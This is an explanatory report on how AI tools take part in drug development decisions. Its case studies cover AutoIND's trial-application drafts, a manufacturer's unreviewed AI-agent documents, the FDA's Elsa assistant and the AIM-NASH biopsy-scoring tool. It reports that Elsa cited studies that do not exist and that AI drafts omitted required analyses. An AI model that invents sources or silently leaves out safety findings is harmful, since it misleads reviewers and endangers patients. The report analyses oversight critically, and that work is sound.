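# How AI is used in drug development decisions and how people review them

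## What decisions go into developing a drug, and when does AI take part in one?

Drug development is the process of turning a molecule that might treat a disease into a medicine that doctors can prescribe. It starts with laboratory discovery and animal studies, then moves on to trials in people, an application to a government agency and large-scale manufacture. It continues while the medicine is on sale, because rare side effects often show up only then. Throughout, people must use incomplete evidence to decide things like which molecule to keep, what dose to give and whether a batch of tablets may leave the factory. Artificial intelligence (AI) now supplies some of the text, scores and rankings they use to make these decisions.

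The sponsor is the company or institution legally responsible for a clinical trial or a drug application. The US definition, which UNC (the University of North Carolina) reprints in its glossary of clinical research, also includes government agencies and individuals. Investigators, not sponsors, usually treat trial participants. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines investigators as the individuals under whose immediate direction participants receive the drug. The regulator is the public agency that judges the sponsor's evidence. In the United States this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in the European Union it is the European Medicines Agency. Binding rules of good practice cover laboratory work, clinical trials, manufacturing and safety monitoring. The industry calls these rules GxP, where the x stands for the field, as in GMP for good manufacturing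 practice.

### The stages and their decisions

In discovery, the sponsor's chemists and biologists screen large numbers of molecules and pick a few to pursue. A head of research or an internal committee usually approves the choice, and no regulator has to approve it.

Studies in the laboratory and in animals then provide detailed information on dosing and toxicity. Researchers review these findings and decide whether to test the drug in people, according to *Drug Development Overview* from Biotility at the University of Florida. The sponsor takes responsibility for that decision by filing an investigational new drug application, or IND. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research for patients, the IND contains the animal data, manufacturing information, the study plan (called the protocol), any earlier results in people and information about the investigator.

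FDA specialists, including a medical officer, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist, have 30 days to review the application. They can stop or delay the trial with a clinical hold, for example if the risk to participants is unreasonable or the investigators are not qualified. According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures Clinical Hold*, the hold is typically ordered by the director of the responsible review division or someone acting on the director's behalf. A local ethics panel, called the institutional review board, must also review the study.

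In phase 1, between 20 and 100 people take the drug over several months, and a typical decision is whether to raise the dose. The sponsor's physicians and the investigators usually decide this together, under a protocol both have signed. Phase 2 enrols up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years. These trials are too small to show whether the drug is beneficial, but when they end, the sponsor's senior management has to decide whether to pay for phase 3, and signs off on the money. Phase 3 runs for one to four years with 300 to 3,000 patients, and researchers design it to show whether the drug helps a specific population. Much in this phase depends on who qualifies to take part, which is decided before the first patient enrols. The sponsor signs the protocol that sets the criteria, and the investigators sign that they will follow it.

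By the FDA's rough figures, 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25 to 30% from phase 3. Together, these rates mean that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 move on from phase 3.

The sponsor files a marketing application for each drug that gets this far. FDA review teams examine all the submitted data and decide whether to approve the drug, according to the FDA's *The Drug Development Process*. A senior agency official signs the decision letter.

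During manufacturing, the quality unit, a department inside the manufacturer with its own legal authority, decides whether each batch may be released. The eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* makes this department responsible for approving or rejecting ingredients, packaging, labels and finished products, as well as every procedure or specification that affects the drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires the unit to review and approve all production and control records before a batch is released. It also requires the manufacturer to investigate any unexplained discrepancy, extending the investigation to other batches and products if necessary.

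Safety monitoring begins with the first trial and continues after approval. If a patient's liver fails a week after the first tablet, for example, a physician in the sponsor's safety department usually assesses whether the drug caused it and signs the assessment. Once a product is on the market, the FDA also does its own safety monitoring and may reach a different conclusion.

So the sponsor makes most of these decisions. The FDA gives sponsors wide latitude even in designing trials, and they don't have to take its suggestions. The regulator makes fewer decisions, but it can stop a trial or keep a drug off the market.

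### What the FDA means by AI, and why it now writes "super intelligence"

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* defines AI broadly as a machine-based system that is given objectives by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This covers both a statistical model that predicts liver damage and a chatbot that writes trial reports. Between 2016 and 2023, the agency's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components. Such submissions now come from the laboratory, clinical, manufacturing and post-marketing stages.

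Recent US pages call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI". Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to use these terms instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" (full text reprinted in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The FDA (2026) adopted the new wording for its public documents from 16 November.

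The meaning has not changed, because the order uses the definition of artificial intelligence already in US law. An FDA page about SI may therefore be about quite modest software, not the hypothetical machines, far more intelligent than people, that "superintelligence" means elsewhere. Existing guidance stays in force as written, quotations from statutes keep the old term, and sponsors have no new duty. Both names will appear side by side for some time. For example, a central FDA page (2026) introduces SI as "formerly known as artificial intelligence or AI" and links to a drug page with the old title.

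A substantive change is still possible. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note on the order, points out that the order gave the President's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, though only Congress can enact one.

### One model, three roles

AI's part in a decision can be judged by what people do with its output. A drafting tool produces text that has no effect until a person edits and adopts it. Decision support provides a score, ranking, summary or recommendation that a person weighs when deciding. A decision system produces output that determines what happens next unless someone intervenes.

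These definitions don't refer to how the software works, so one model can meet all of them. Suppose a sponsor uses a language model, a program trained to read and write text, on reports of side effects. On Monday the model serves as a drafting tool. It writes up the case of the patient with liver failure, and a safety physician corrects the text against the hospital notes and signs it. On Tuesday it becomes decision support, because the sponsor has it add a score for how likely it is that the drug was the cause, and the physician considers the score along with the notes. On Wednesday it becomes a decision system, without any change to the model itself, when someone in the IT department connects the score to the case queue so that any case scoring below 0.2 closes automatically.

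To test whether a model is making a decision, one can ask if the case would close without any action from the person handling it. If the model has only written a draft, or the decision needs a person's judgement, the case stays open until that person acts.

The FDA's AI assistant, Elsa, shows how easily one tool can take on several roles. *Reimagining drug regulation in the age of AI* (Singh, Zhou and Auclair, 2025) lists summarising side-effect reports and identifying inspection targets among its tasks, and says it is not yet involved in regulatory decision-making. This is true if "regulatory decision" means approving a drug, but choosing which factory to inspect is also a decision, and a tool that proposes the factory provides at least decision support.

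By May 2026, Elsa was being used for a wider range of tasks. In Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, a law firm's account of a food and drug law conference, FDA officials describe its use for drafting and literature review. They say it also helps decide how to answer Freedom of Information Act requests, for instance by determining whether a sponsor has acknowledged that an application exists. A mistake in that determination could reveal a company's confidential plans.

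The FDA says its staff may use AI in an "assistive capacity" in reviews, inspections and investigations, according to Keller and Heckman's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026). That is the intended role, but whether a given use stays assistive depends on what staff do with the output in practice.

### Three awkward cases

These definitions can be hard to apply to real work. For example, a model condenses 300 side-effect reports into two pages, and a safety committee reads those pages to decide whether the drug needs a new warning. The sponsor probably bought the model as a drafting tool, but that label no longer fits because nobody checks the summary against the reports. The summary is decision support for the committee's decision about the warning, since people weigh it. But the model alone decided which reports to mention. If it left out four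 cases of liver failure, the committee won't learn of them, however carefully it deliberates.

So an output's role depends on the decision it is used for, and a single output can have two roles at once. This is one reason the FDA, in its draft guidance of January 2025, asks for a model's context of use, meaning its exact role and scope in answering one stated question.

A ranked list can also be both decision support and a decision system. Suppose a model ranks 2,000 molecules by how promising they look, and the chemists have time to review about ten. For those ten, the list is decision support, because the chemists examine the structures, debate them and reject some. For the other 1,990, it is a decision system, because they are dropped without anyone looking at them. Mistakes among these are harder to notice. A poor molecule in the top ten still has to pass a chemist's review and a laboratory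 test, but nobody examines a good one ranked 40th. The chemists are free to look further down the list, but the definition depends on what happens unless someone intervenes. If in practice nobody looks further, the cut-off at ten determines which molecules are dropped. A team that regularly examined a few lower-ranked molecules would have a better claim to be using the list as decision support.

The third case is a default that stands unless someone objects, which counts as a decision system under the definition. Drug law contains such a default. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), an IND goes into effect thirty days after the FDA receives it, or sooner if the agency gives the go-ahead, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. A trial in humans can therefore begin without the FDA's explicit approval. This is tolerable because a team of specialists has the job of reading the application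 during those thirty days, and a named official can stop the trial. A default may be quite safe when someone reviews each case attentively, even though the example of the self-closing case queue makes it sound reckless.

When a decision takes effect unless someone objects, silence doesn't show whether a reviewer read the file and agreed or never opened it. Batch release instead requires approval. Nothing leaves the factory until the quality unit has approved the records, so inattention delays a shipment rather than letting a bad one through. An AI output can be subject to either kind of gate. If a person must check or approve the output before it takes effect, there is a human in the loop. If it takes effect unless a person objects, it is a decision system, however many people are notified. An agent, which is an AI system that plans steps and uses software tools to reach a goal a person has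 set, may pass through several gates of both kinds in one task.

### Review, reproduction and re-derivation

People can check an AI output by review, reproduction or re-derivation, though everyday speech tends not to distinguish between them. Review is reading the output and judging whether it looks right. Reproduction is running the same system again on the same input to see whether it gives the same output. In re-derivation, a qualified person reaches a conclusion from the source evidence without using the AI's answer, then compares the two.

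In the case of the patient with liver failure, the model might answer that the drug was probably not the cause. A physician reviews this answer by reading it with its reasons and judging whether they are plausible. To reproduce it, the physician submits the case again. Getting the same answer shows that the system is consistent, but it could be repeating a mistake. To re-derive it, a physician who has not seen the answer reads the hospital notes, the blood tests and the list of other medicines, forms a judgement, and only then looks at the model's answer.

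This report uses "re-derivation" as a descriptive term, and it probably won't appear in the rules. Regulators mostly write of review, verification and oversight. Singh and colleagues, for example, name human oversight as one focus of the US and European guidance on AI in drug development. These words can describe anything from a thorough check to a brief one. The quality unit's review of a batch covers all the production and control records, which brings it close to the source evidence. A safety committee that reads a two-page summary has also reviewed the matter, in the ordinary sense of the word. Where a rule or a company procedure calls for human review, it is therefore useful to know which materials the reviewer had.

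## How did AI move from drafting documents to shaping decisions?

Drug companies and regulators first gave their staff language models mainly as writing aids. The model drafted or summarised documents, and an expert checked the text before anyone relied on it. Many people still work this way. But a draft can start to shape decisions simply because its readers stop checking the evidence behind it.

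Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show how AI can move from drafting documents to shaping decisions: a study of AI-written trial applications, a Michigan manufacturer that had AI agents write its quality documents, and the FDA's AI assistant, Elsa. They are not a representative sample, since a company whose experts correct its AI drafts has no reason to appear in a warning letter or a news report.

### AutoIND and the first draft of a trial application

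Before testing a drug in people, a sponsor has to summarise its laboratory and animal findings in an IND, the application to start human trials. These summaries often draw on 50 to 70 separate study reports. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could write the first draft. The software company Weave, which owns the tool tested, AutoIND, ran the study with the drug maker Takeda.

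The team used two past Takeda applications that the FDA had already cleared. The June 2021 application used 61 study reports with 18,870 pages, and the January 2024 application used 58 reports with 11,425 pages. AutoIND extracted the text from these files, sorted it by section and inserted it into prompts that followed Takeda's style guide. GPT-4 Turbo then drafted the summaries of pharmacology (what the drug does to the body), pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs and clears it) and toxicology. A regulatory writer and an engineer had tuned the prompts on five reports from each application, and they left those reports out of the quality assessment.

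The drafts took 3.7 hours for the older application and 2.6 hours for the newer one. Takeda's writers estimated from experience that each would take about 100 hours manually, which gives a saving of around 97%. The team recorded only the AI times, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the saving would exceed 90% even if the writers had needed only 50 hours. A more serious limitation is that the team did not measure how long an expert would need to make the first drafts fit to file.

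One experienced regulatory writer assessed the drafts' quality, giving each draft 0 to 3 points on each criterion in seven categories, including correctness, completeness and emphasis. The drafts earned 69.58% and 77.85% of the possible points. These scores are hard to judge because the paper gives no score for the summaries that Takeda's own writers had produced.

The drafts scored above 89% for correctness in every section, but the toxicology summaries scored only 6.7% for emphasis for the older application and 37% for the newer one, because they described methods at length and gave little space to results. Their completeness scores were 32% and 59%, respectively. The drafts were also three to five times as long as text by an expert. A reader could have missed the most important finding even though most of the sentences were true.

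The remaining errors in the drafts included false claims that an effect grew with the dose, a wrong time of onset, and at least one result with its direction reversed. About 35% of the summaries also lacked essential elements of the study design, which could mean the number of animals in each group or the dosing schedule.

Eser and colleagues nevertheless report that they found no critical regulatory errors, and this is difficult to reconcile with their own definition. They had defined a critical error in advance as any misstatement or omission likely to change how a regulator reads the drug's safety, efficacy or compliance, and they gave two examples:

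- Leaving out the dose-formulation analysis, a laboratory check that the animals' doses really contained the stated amount of drug. The drafts left out this required analysis every time.
- Giving a wrong "no observed adverse effect level", the highest dose at which researchers saw no harm. The drafts assigned such levels to test-tube experiments, where there is no animal to harm.

The expert panel thought that no single error would necessarily have prevented an application from being accepted, and perhaps that is what the team meant. But the drafts did contain critical errors under the written definition. The paper's estimate that 10 to 25% of the content needed revision is hard to reconcile with its finding that 70 to 80% of cases needed cutting.

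Takeda and Weave paid for the study, and most of its authors hold shares in one of the two companies. The AI drafts never went to the FDA, so it is unknown how a regulator would have reacted to them. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, and a current model would probably make fewer factual mistakes. It is less clear that a current model would emphasize the right findings, because which finding deserves the most space depends on what the reader has to decide.

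That reader may be a manager at the sponsor who must decide whether to start human trials, or an FDA specialist who has 30 days to stop them. The specialists receive the full reports along with the summaries, but reading 18,870 pages in 30 days would mean reading 629 pages a day. Even a team that divides the work will use the summaries to choose which reports to open. An attentive specialist will ask for the dose-formulation analysis if it is missing, but may not know to ask about a sign of liver damage in the middle of 40 pages about laboratory methods.

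Eser and colleagues expect the same workflow to suit marketing applications, safety reports and changes to trial protocols. Several of these documents bear more directly on decisions than a summary of animal studies does. A draft safety report, for example, may already contain a view on whether the drug caused the reported harm.

### Purolea and the requirement nobody mentioned

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The FDA inspected its factory from 28 to 30 October 2025 and sent the owner a warning letter on 2 April 2026 (FDA, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). According to the law firm DLA Piper, this was the first time the FDA had cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in meeting its manufacturing duties (*FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing*, 2026).

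Most of the letter describes failings that the FDA does not attribute to AI. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas, and a loading door that opened the production area to the outdoors. The firm released products without testing them for microbes and did not adequately test its ingredients, including some at high risk of a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere. Its quality unit did not ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The firm also sold products for shingles and genital herpes that the FDA regards as unapproved new drugs.

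The AI finding is narrower. The firm told the investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which are the instructions that staff follow for every batch. The FDA objected to the firm's failure to review these documents to make sure they were accurate and met the rules, not to its use of AI to create them. The quality unit is responsible for that review, whether a person or an AI wrote the documents.

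The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed its products without process validation. Before selling anything, a manufacturer must validate its process by showing with data that it reliably yields a product that meets its specifications. The firm replied that it had not known about this requirement because the AI agent it used had never told it.

According to the firm, it used AI agents to help with compliance, and the documents they produced didn't mention validation. Nobody at the firm knew the rules well enough to notice, so it made its drugs and shipped them to customers unvalidated. Nobody had considered whether to skip validation, but the omission had the same effect as a decision to skip it. The firm had used the agents to draft documents, but because nobody checked the drafts, a gap in them determined what the firm did.

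Careful proofreading would probably not have caught the problem, because a document was missing and the existing ones could all have been accurate. To notice a missing document, a person needs a list of the legal requirements from a source other than the AI that wrote the drafts.

The specifications could have caused a different problem. A specification sets the limits a product must meet, such as how much of an ingredient a tablet may contain, and the quality unit judges every batch against it. If an agent sets a limit too loosely and nobody checks it, the laboratory can test every batch correctly and still pass bad ones. The letter contains no finding that Purolea's limits were wrong, but a single unreviewed draft can determine whether hundreds of later batches pass.

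It is uncertain how much the AI contributed to Purolea's problems. The published letter has redactions where it describes the agents, and it omits the firm's prompts and the output. The claim that the AI never mentioned validation therefore comes only from the firm, which had an obvious reason to blame its software. A company that did not test its products for microbes might well have skipped validation without AI.

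The FDA did not accept the explanation as an excuse. Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an agent. The FDA also advised the firm to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation. The audit is probably more useful than the review for finding a missing requirement, since a reviewer can only clear what an agent has produced.

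An attorney interviewed for *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the warning does not mean that the FDA opposes AI. The agency was expanding its own use of AI at the time.

### Elsa and the FDA's own files

The FDA launched Elsa, an AI tool for its staff, in June 2025. Its first uses included summarising side-effect reports, comparing drug labels and generating code (McNulty, 2025, *FDA Launches Agency-Wide AI Tool to Aid in Scientific Review*). The agency called the launch an "initial step" and planned to bring AI into more of its processes, according to *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool Elsa*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

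Later that month Jeremy Walsh, the agency's chief AI officer, told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate", meaning that it could not make up facts or sources. When staff worked on documents, he said, Elsa had to give citations that they could check, and several people looked at anything before the FDA sent it out. RAPS's *FDA* (2025) includes his later clarification that Elsa could not hallucinate if a user pointed it at a document library and it had to cite from there. Without a library, he said, it could hallucinate like any other language model.

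Even the corrected claim seems too strong. A forced citation can show that a document exists, but somebody still has to open it to check whether it supports the sentence. Walsh did say that the agency trained and reminded its staff to verify Elsa's output. By his figures, about 6,000 of them used it each week.

In July 2025 CNN published accounts from inside the FDA about Elsa, the agency's AI tool. A short version carried by NBC Palm Springs (2025) reported that three employees had seen Elsa cite studies that do not exist. Elsa also had no access to many of the documents that staff need to judge whether a product is safe and effective. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said that week that nobody had to use AI tools.

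Of the six current and former employees CNN spoke to, three described Elsa as helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, according to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. But Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* quotes one source who warned, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable."

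Six people's accounts are too few to establish an error rate for a tool with thousands of users, and the reports do not link any invented study to a wrong decision about a drug. Still, the employees' accounts and Walsh's can both be true, because Walsh described the checks the agency expects and the employee described days when there is no time for them.

In December 2025 the FDA announced plans to use AI agents in pre-approval product reviews, inspections and administrative work, as Bilodeau (2026) notes in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* She also cites a Bipartisan Policy Center study that found the number of AI uses the FDA reported rose 148% between 2024 and 2025.

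On 6 May 2026 the FDA (2026) announced Elsa 4.0, which lets staff build custom agents, generate documents, analyse numerical data and search the web. But a year earlier, Walsh had said he did not know whether Elsa would ever have real-time internet access, and had called exposing it to the internet a big security risk. The FDA says Elsa is still not connected to the internet and reaches web data only through a secure feature.

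The agency also moved more than 40 sources of application and submission data into one platform, HALO, and began connecting it to Elsa. Until then, staff had to upload documents to each chat. In the announcement, Walsh said he expected Elsa to soon become the main way to access the agency's systems.

By this time Elsa and related tools were doing more than summarising. Skadden's account of a conference that same month describes a pilot in which AI identifies low-risk factories for one-day screening inspections. FDA officials there also acknowledged using AI in connection with warning letters about drug advertising, although the agency had said publicly that it did not use AI for enforcement. As safeguards, they said, the FDA tests model outputs against its own datasets, and a technical link between the models and its databases records what the system retrieves for auditing. They said an inspection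 run entirely by AI was still theoretical.

In its May announcement, the FDA makes its strongest promise about human checks, stating that its staff are involved at every stage so that experts verify all inputs, all analytic processes and the implementation of outputs. This is hard to believe literally of a tool that searches large document collections, because staff would have to read everything that went into an answer. More likely, they check some of the sources some of the time. The announcement gives no figures on how often staff open a source or how many errors they find. Chew and Hauke (2026), in *FDA's HALO Platform And Elsa 4.0*, a column for trial sponsors, conclude that the FDA's assurances matter but do not remove the practical risks.

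The people who gave these assurances soon left. Makary resigned in May 2026, and by the end of July Walsh and Sridhar Mantha, the acting chief information officer, had also left. Kyle Diamantas, who took over as acting commissioner, said that AI remained a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, an executive in AI and regulatory strategy, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now led and governed the agency-wide efforts. In September the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services, partly filled this leadership gap by selecting Jared Seehafer as the FDA's first deputy commissioner for technology and artificial intelligence.

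Diamantas then also resigned, effective 4 December. Sara Brenner became the next acting commissioner, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026). Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that some analysts now expect the FDA to have no permanent chief for the rest of President Trump's term.

In mid-November, when the FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*), its public page on AI still described tools for helping its employees. So the agency kept its commitment to AI after Makary and Walsh left, but outsiders can't easily tell who now makes sure that staff check the AI's output.

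### How a draft steers a decision

AutoIND, Elsa and Purolea's agents had no authority to approve or reject anything. They could influence decisions only through the information they gave people or left out.

One way AI can shape a decision is by selecting which documents the reviewer sees. When an FDA reviewer had to upload documents to Elsa, she chose them and knew which documents the answer was based on. Once Elsa can search the agency's files directly, the software makes much of that choice. Suppose she asks whether a drug has shown any sign of liver damage, and the search finds nine of the ten relevant reports. She can open every citation, confirm every sentence and still miss the tenth report. An audit trail would help, but only if somebody compares the list of retrieved documents with a list of those the search should have found.

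Framing affects how readers weigh the evidence they receive. Steven Musser, a senior official in the FDA's food programme, gave an example at the conference that Skadden covered. An AI tool may report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without assessing the quality of any of the studies. The three might be the only careful ones. A toxicologist who sees that count before opening a single paper already expects the substance to be dangerous, and is harder to persuade with the three papers that disagree.

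The label "low-risk" could have a similar effect in the inspection pilot. Inspectors tend to find less in one day at a factory than in a week. If the AI wrongly labeled a factory low-risk, a clean result from the one-day visit could seem to confirm the label.

Omissions in a draft are difficult to catch because, unlike a wrong number, they leave nothing for a reviewer to compare with the source. Some AutoIND drafts left out the results of the control groups, the animals that did not receive the drug, and used phrases like "at higher doses" instead of giving figures. A draft might correctly state that liver enzymes rose at higher doses, but without the control results and the actual doses, reviewers cannot tell whether the drug was responsible or how close the harmful dose was to the one planned for people. They need that information to set a safe starting dose.

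A pre-filled answer can influence a decision because changing it takes more effort than accepting it. Suppose a model fills in a side-effect report and enters "not related to the drug" in the field for the cause. A physician who agrees can sign at once, but one who disagrees has to change the entry and probably explain why. A blank field would have required her to form a view herself. The pre-filled form still needs her signature, so officially a person makes every assessment, but the model's answer will tend to stand when she is tired, busy or only slightly doubtful.

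The time available for independent reading may matter most, because all the other problems get worse without it. Writing a summary by hand takes a long time partly because the writer has to read the studies, so at least one person in the company ends up knowing what is in them. When AI drafts the summary, nobody reads the studies unless someone plans for that separately.

Managers may not notice this loss, since the document looks the same or more thorough. If a draft now takes four hours and they move the deadline forward by two weeks, the expert who signs it may have an afternoon to absorb evidence she used to spend two weeks with. The same could happen at the FDA. Officials at the conference said that staff used to spend about half their time gathering the information they needed for a review, and that AI was cutting this dramatically. Some of that work was surely tedious, but reviewers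 who search through old files by hand also come across things they weren't looking for.

Before AI, human writers also chose what to include and how to frame it. Takeda's estimate of 100 hours for 18,870 pages allows less than 20 seconds a page, including the writing, so its writers cannot have read every page closely. But a colleague can ask a human writer which reports she skimmed and why she thought a finding was unimportant. The writer has also usually seen similar drugs before and knows roughly where problems tend to appear.

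### The case that a draft is still a draft

There is a good argument that an AI draft is still only a draft. Junior staff have always written documents for senior people to correct and sign, and nobody says that the junior writer made the decision. If an expert reviews an AI draft, edits it and takes responsibility for it, the document is hers. Walsh's point about layers of review supports this argument, as does the FDA's position on Purolea. The agency allowed AI drafting in principle and asked only that a person in the quality unit review and clear the result.

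The AutoIND study offers some support for this. Human experts found the serious gaps in the drafts, including the missing dose-formulation analyses. Eser and colleagues propose that, before filing, a specialist refine the text, then trace its statements to the sources and check that it is complete. They also argue that AI drafting frees experts for questions of judgement and can make an application more consistent, since large teams of writers tend to differ in tone, terminology and emphasis.

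None of the three cases documents every step from an AI draft to a wrong decision about a drug. The AutoIND study recorded errors in AI drafts, but nobody used those drafts to make a decision. In the Purolea case, the bad outcome is clear, but the AI's output is not public. The reports about Elsa describe invented studies that employees noticed. The idea that drafts influence decisions therefore rests partly on reasoning about how people work, and someone who trusts expert review can fairly ask for more evidence.

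Still, the argument depends on what the expert does. The assessor in the AutoIND study had a detailed scoring guide and the specific job of finding faults. A reviewer with a filing deadline works under different conditions, and automation bias makes it easier to let a plausible draft through. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own check would have exposed the error. Taking responsibility for a document doesn't solve this. Purolea's owner was fully responsible by law for the firm's documents, but nobody at the firm knew what was missing from them.

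The argument is convincing when the expert knows what the document should contain and has the sources and the time to use them. A toxicologist who has read the key studies and then corrects an AI summary of them is using the AI as a drafting tool. If she only has time for the summary, she may edit just as many sentences and sign the same form, but her view of the drug comes from the summary.

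## Where do AI systems already make or steer decisions in drug development?

AutoIND and Elsa influence decisions through text that people read. Other AI systems produce numbers and lists that affect decisions more directly. A score can determine whether a patient enters a trial and whether the drug appears to work. A prediction can reduce the number of participants a trial needs, and a ranking can determine which report of a side effect a physician reads first.

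The evidence for these uses varies widely. A tool that scores liver biopsies is the best documented, because European and US regulators have both examined it.

### AIM-NASH and the scoring of liver biopsies

Metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH) is a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. PathAI, a company in Boston, developed a tool that appears as both AIM-NASH and AIM-MASH because the disease used to be called NASH.

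In MASH trials, a pathologist examines a small piece of each patient's liver and gives it four scores. Three describe how active the disease is: steatosis (fat, scored 0 to 3), lobular inflammation (0 to 3) and ballooning (swollen, damaged cells, 0 to 2). The fourth describes fibrosis, or scarring, from 0 (none) to 4 (cirrhosis).

The sponsor first uses these scores to decide who can take part. Most trials require patients' three activity scores to add up to at least 4 and their fibrosis to have reached stage 2. The sponsor uses the scores again at the end of the trial to help determine whether the drug worked. A common endpoint is the share of patients whose fibrosis improved by at least one stage while the rest of the disease did not get worse. A one-point difference in scoring can therefore change whether a patient is eligible or whether their treatment counts as a success.

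Pathologists often differ by a point when they score the same biopsy. In one of PathAI's studies, pairs of pathologists agreed on 70% of steatosis scores, 62% of fibrosis scores, 56% of ballooning scores and 45% of inflammation scores. These figures come from the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), which is also the main public account of how the tool works.

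AIM-NASH analyzes a pair of stained slides that a laboratory has scanned on one approved model of scanner. Neural networks label each pixel as fat, inflammation, a ballooned cell, scar tissue or something else. A second set of networks turns this map into the four scores. PathAI trained the pixel networks on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists, though Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool in fatty liver disease* (2025) gives the number of pathologists as 59. It trained the scoring networks on scores from ten liver pathologists. During training, these networks estimated how much each pathologist tended to score high or low, and they leave out those tendencies when they score a new slide.

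The European Medicines Agency's human medicines committee adopted a favourable opinion on AIM-NASH on 27 February 2025. This was the committee's first such opinion on a method that uses AI, according to the agency's *EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease (MASH)*. The FDA (2025) qualified AIM-NASH on 8 December, its first qualification of an AI drug development tool. Qualification means that the regulator accepts a method for a stated use, so each sponsor doesn't have to justify the method again.

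### What the pathologist may accept or reject

Both regulators treat AIM-NASH as an aid. The FDA says pathologists look at the whole slide and the AI's output before accepting or rejecting the scores, and remain fully responsible for the final interpretation.

According to the European opinion, one central pathologist works with the tool. She first checks that the sample is good enough to score and looks for other findings, such as signs of another disease. Then she accepts or rejects each of the four scores.

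The workflow the agency accepted limits when the pathologist can reject the AI's score. If her reading is within one point of the AI's, she is expected to accept the AI's score. If it differs by two points or more, she rejects the score and a second pathologist reads the slide. If the two can't agree, the first pathologist's scores are final. Individual trials may define their own procedure for what follows a rejection.

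When AIM-NASH scores fibrosis as stage 2 and the pathologist sees stage 3, the pathologist still signs off on stage 2. Many trials count a one-stage improvement as success, so for these patients the AI effectively decides whether the drug worked, even though a qualified person has looked at the slide.

In PathAI's main validation study, one-point disagreements with AIM-NASH occurred in 15 to 22% of cases, depending on the feature. Two-point disagreements ranged from 0.27% of cases for steatosis to 1.83% for fibrosis. The pathologist could therefore reject a score on its merits in fewer than 2% of cases for any feature.

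There is a reasonable case for the rule. Trials have trouble with biopsies because experts' scores differ by a point, and letting each pathologist adjust every AI score would bring that inconsistency back. It is also unclear whether a pathologist who differs from the AI by one point is right, since another expert might well agree with the AI. But the rule makes AIM-NASH a decision system when the difference is one point.

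### How AIM-NASH compared with human readers

The main validation study used 1,501 biopsies from three completed trials. A pair of expert liver pathologists set a reference score for each biopsy, with a third to break ties. Eight other pathologists read the biopsies without AI, giving each biopsy at least three unaided readings. Six experts used AIM-NASH under the workflow above.

PathAI compared both sets of readings with the reference using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement in which small disagreements count less than large ones. Kappa is 1 when two readers always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. To pass, the pathologists using AI had to show that their kappa was no more than 0.1 below that of the unaided readers.

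The European Medicines Agency also published results for the AI working alone:

| Feature | Pathologists without AI | Pathologists with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

AIM-NASH passed on all four features. It was clearly better than unaided readers for inflammation and ballooning, the two features pathologists disagree on most. It made almost no difference for steatosis and fibrosis, and many trial endpoints depend on the fibrosis score.

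The last two columns show that expert review raised agreement by only 0.017 on fibrosis and by 0.003 or less on the other features. Perhaps the AI made few mistakes that a pathologist could have corrected. But the workflow gave pathologists little chance to correct any, because a one-point disagreement didn't change the score. A study that let them overrule the tool freely in half the cases would help separate these explanations.

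The review may still be useful in ways that kappa does not measure. The pathologists could not score some slides (fewer than 4%), and AIM-NASH could not score seven because the images were blurry. A reviewer who keeps a bad slide out of the trial does something valuable, but agreement is calculated only on the slides that remain.

The reference scores are also only expert opinion, and agreement with them was far from perfect. Earlier studies reported kappas of 0.75 to 0.84 between experts on fibrosis, compared with about 0.65 here. PathAI replied that those studies used different samples and made different comparisons. The European agency accepted this but said some questions about the clinical meaning of the comparison remained.

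Pathologists who used AIM-NASH agreed almost completely. On 79 slides that more than one of them read, every pair gave identical inflammation scores, whereas pairs without AI had kappas between -0.047 and 0.466. PathAI's *More Signal, Less Noise* presents it as an advantage that the tool "anchors pathologists". This partly helps a trial, because random differences between readers make a real drug effect harder to see. But two pathologists who start from the same AI score, and may change it only if it is off by two points, will agree even when the score is wrong, so their agreement is closer to repeating that score than to two independent opinions.

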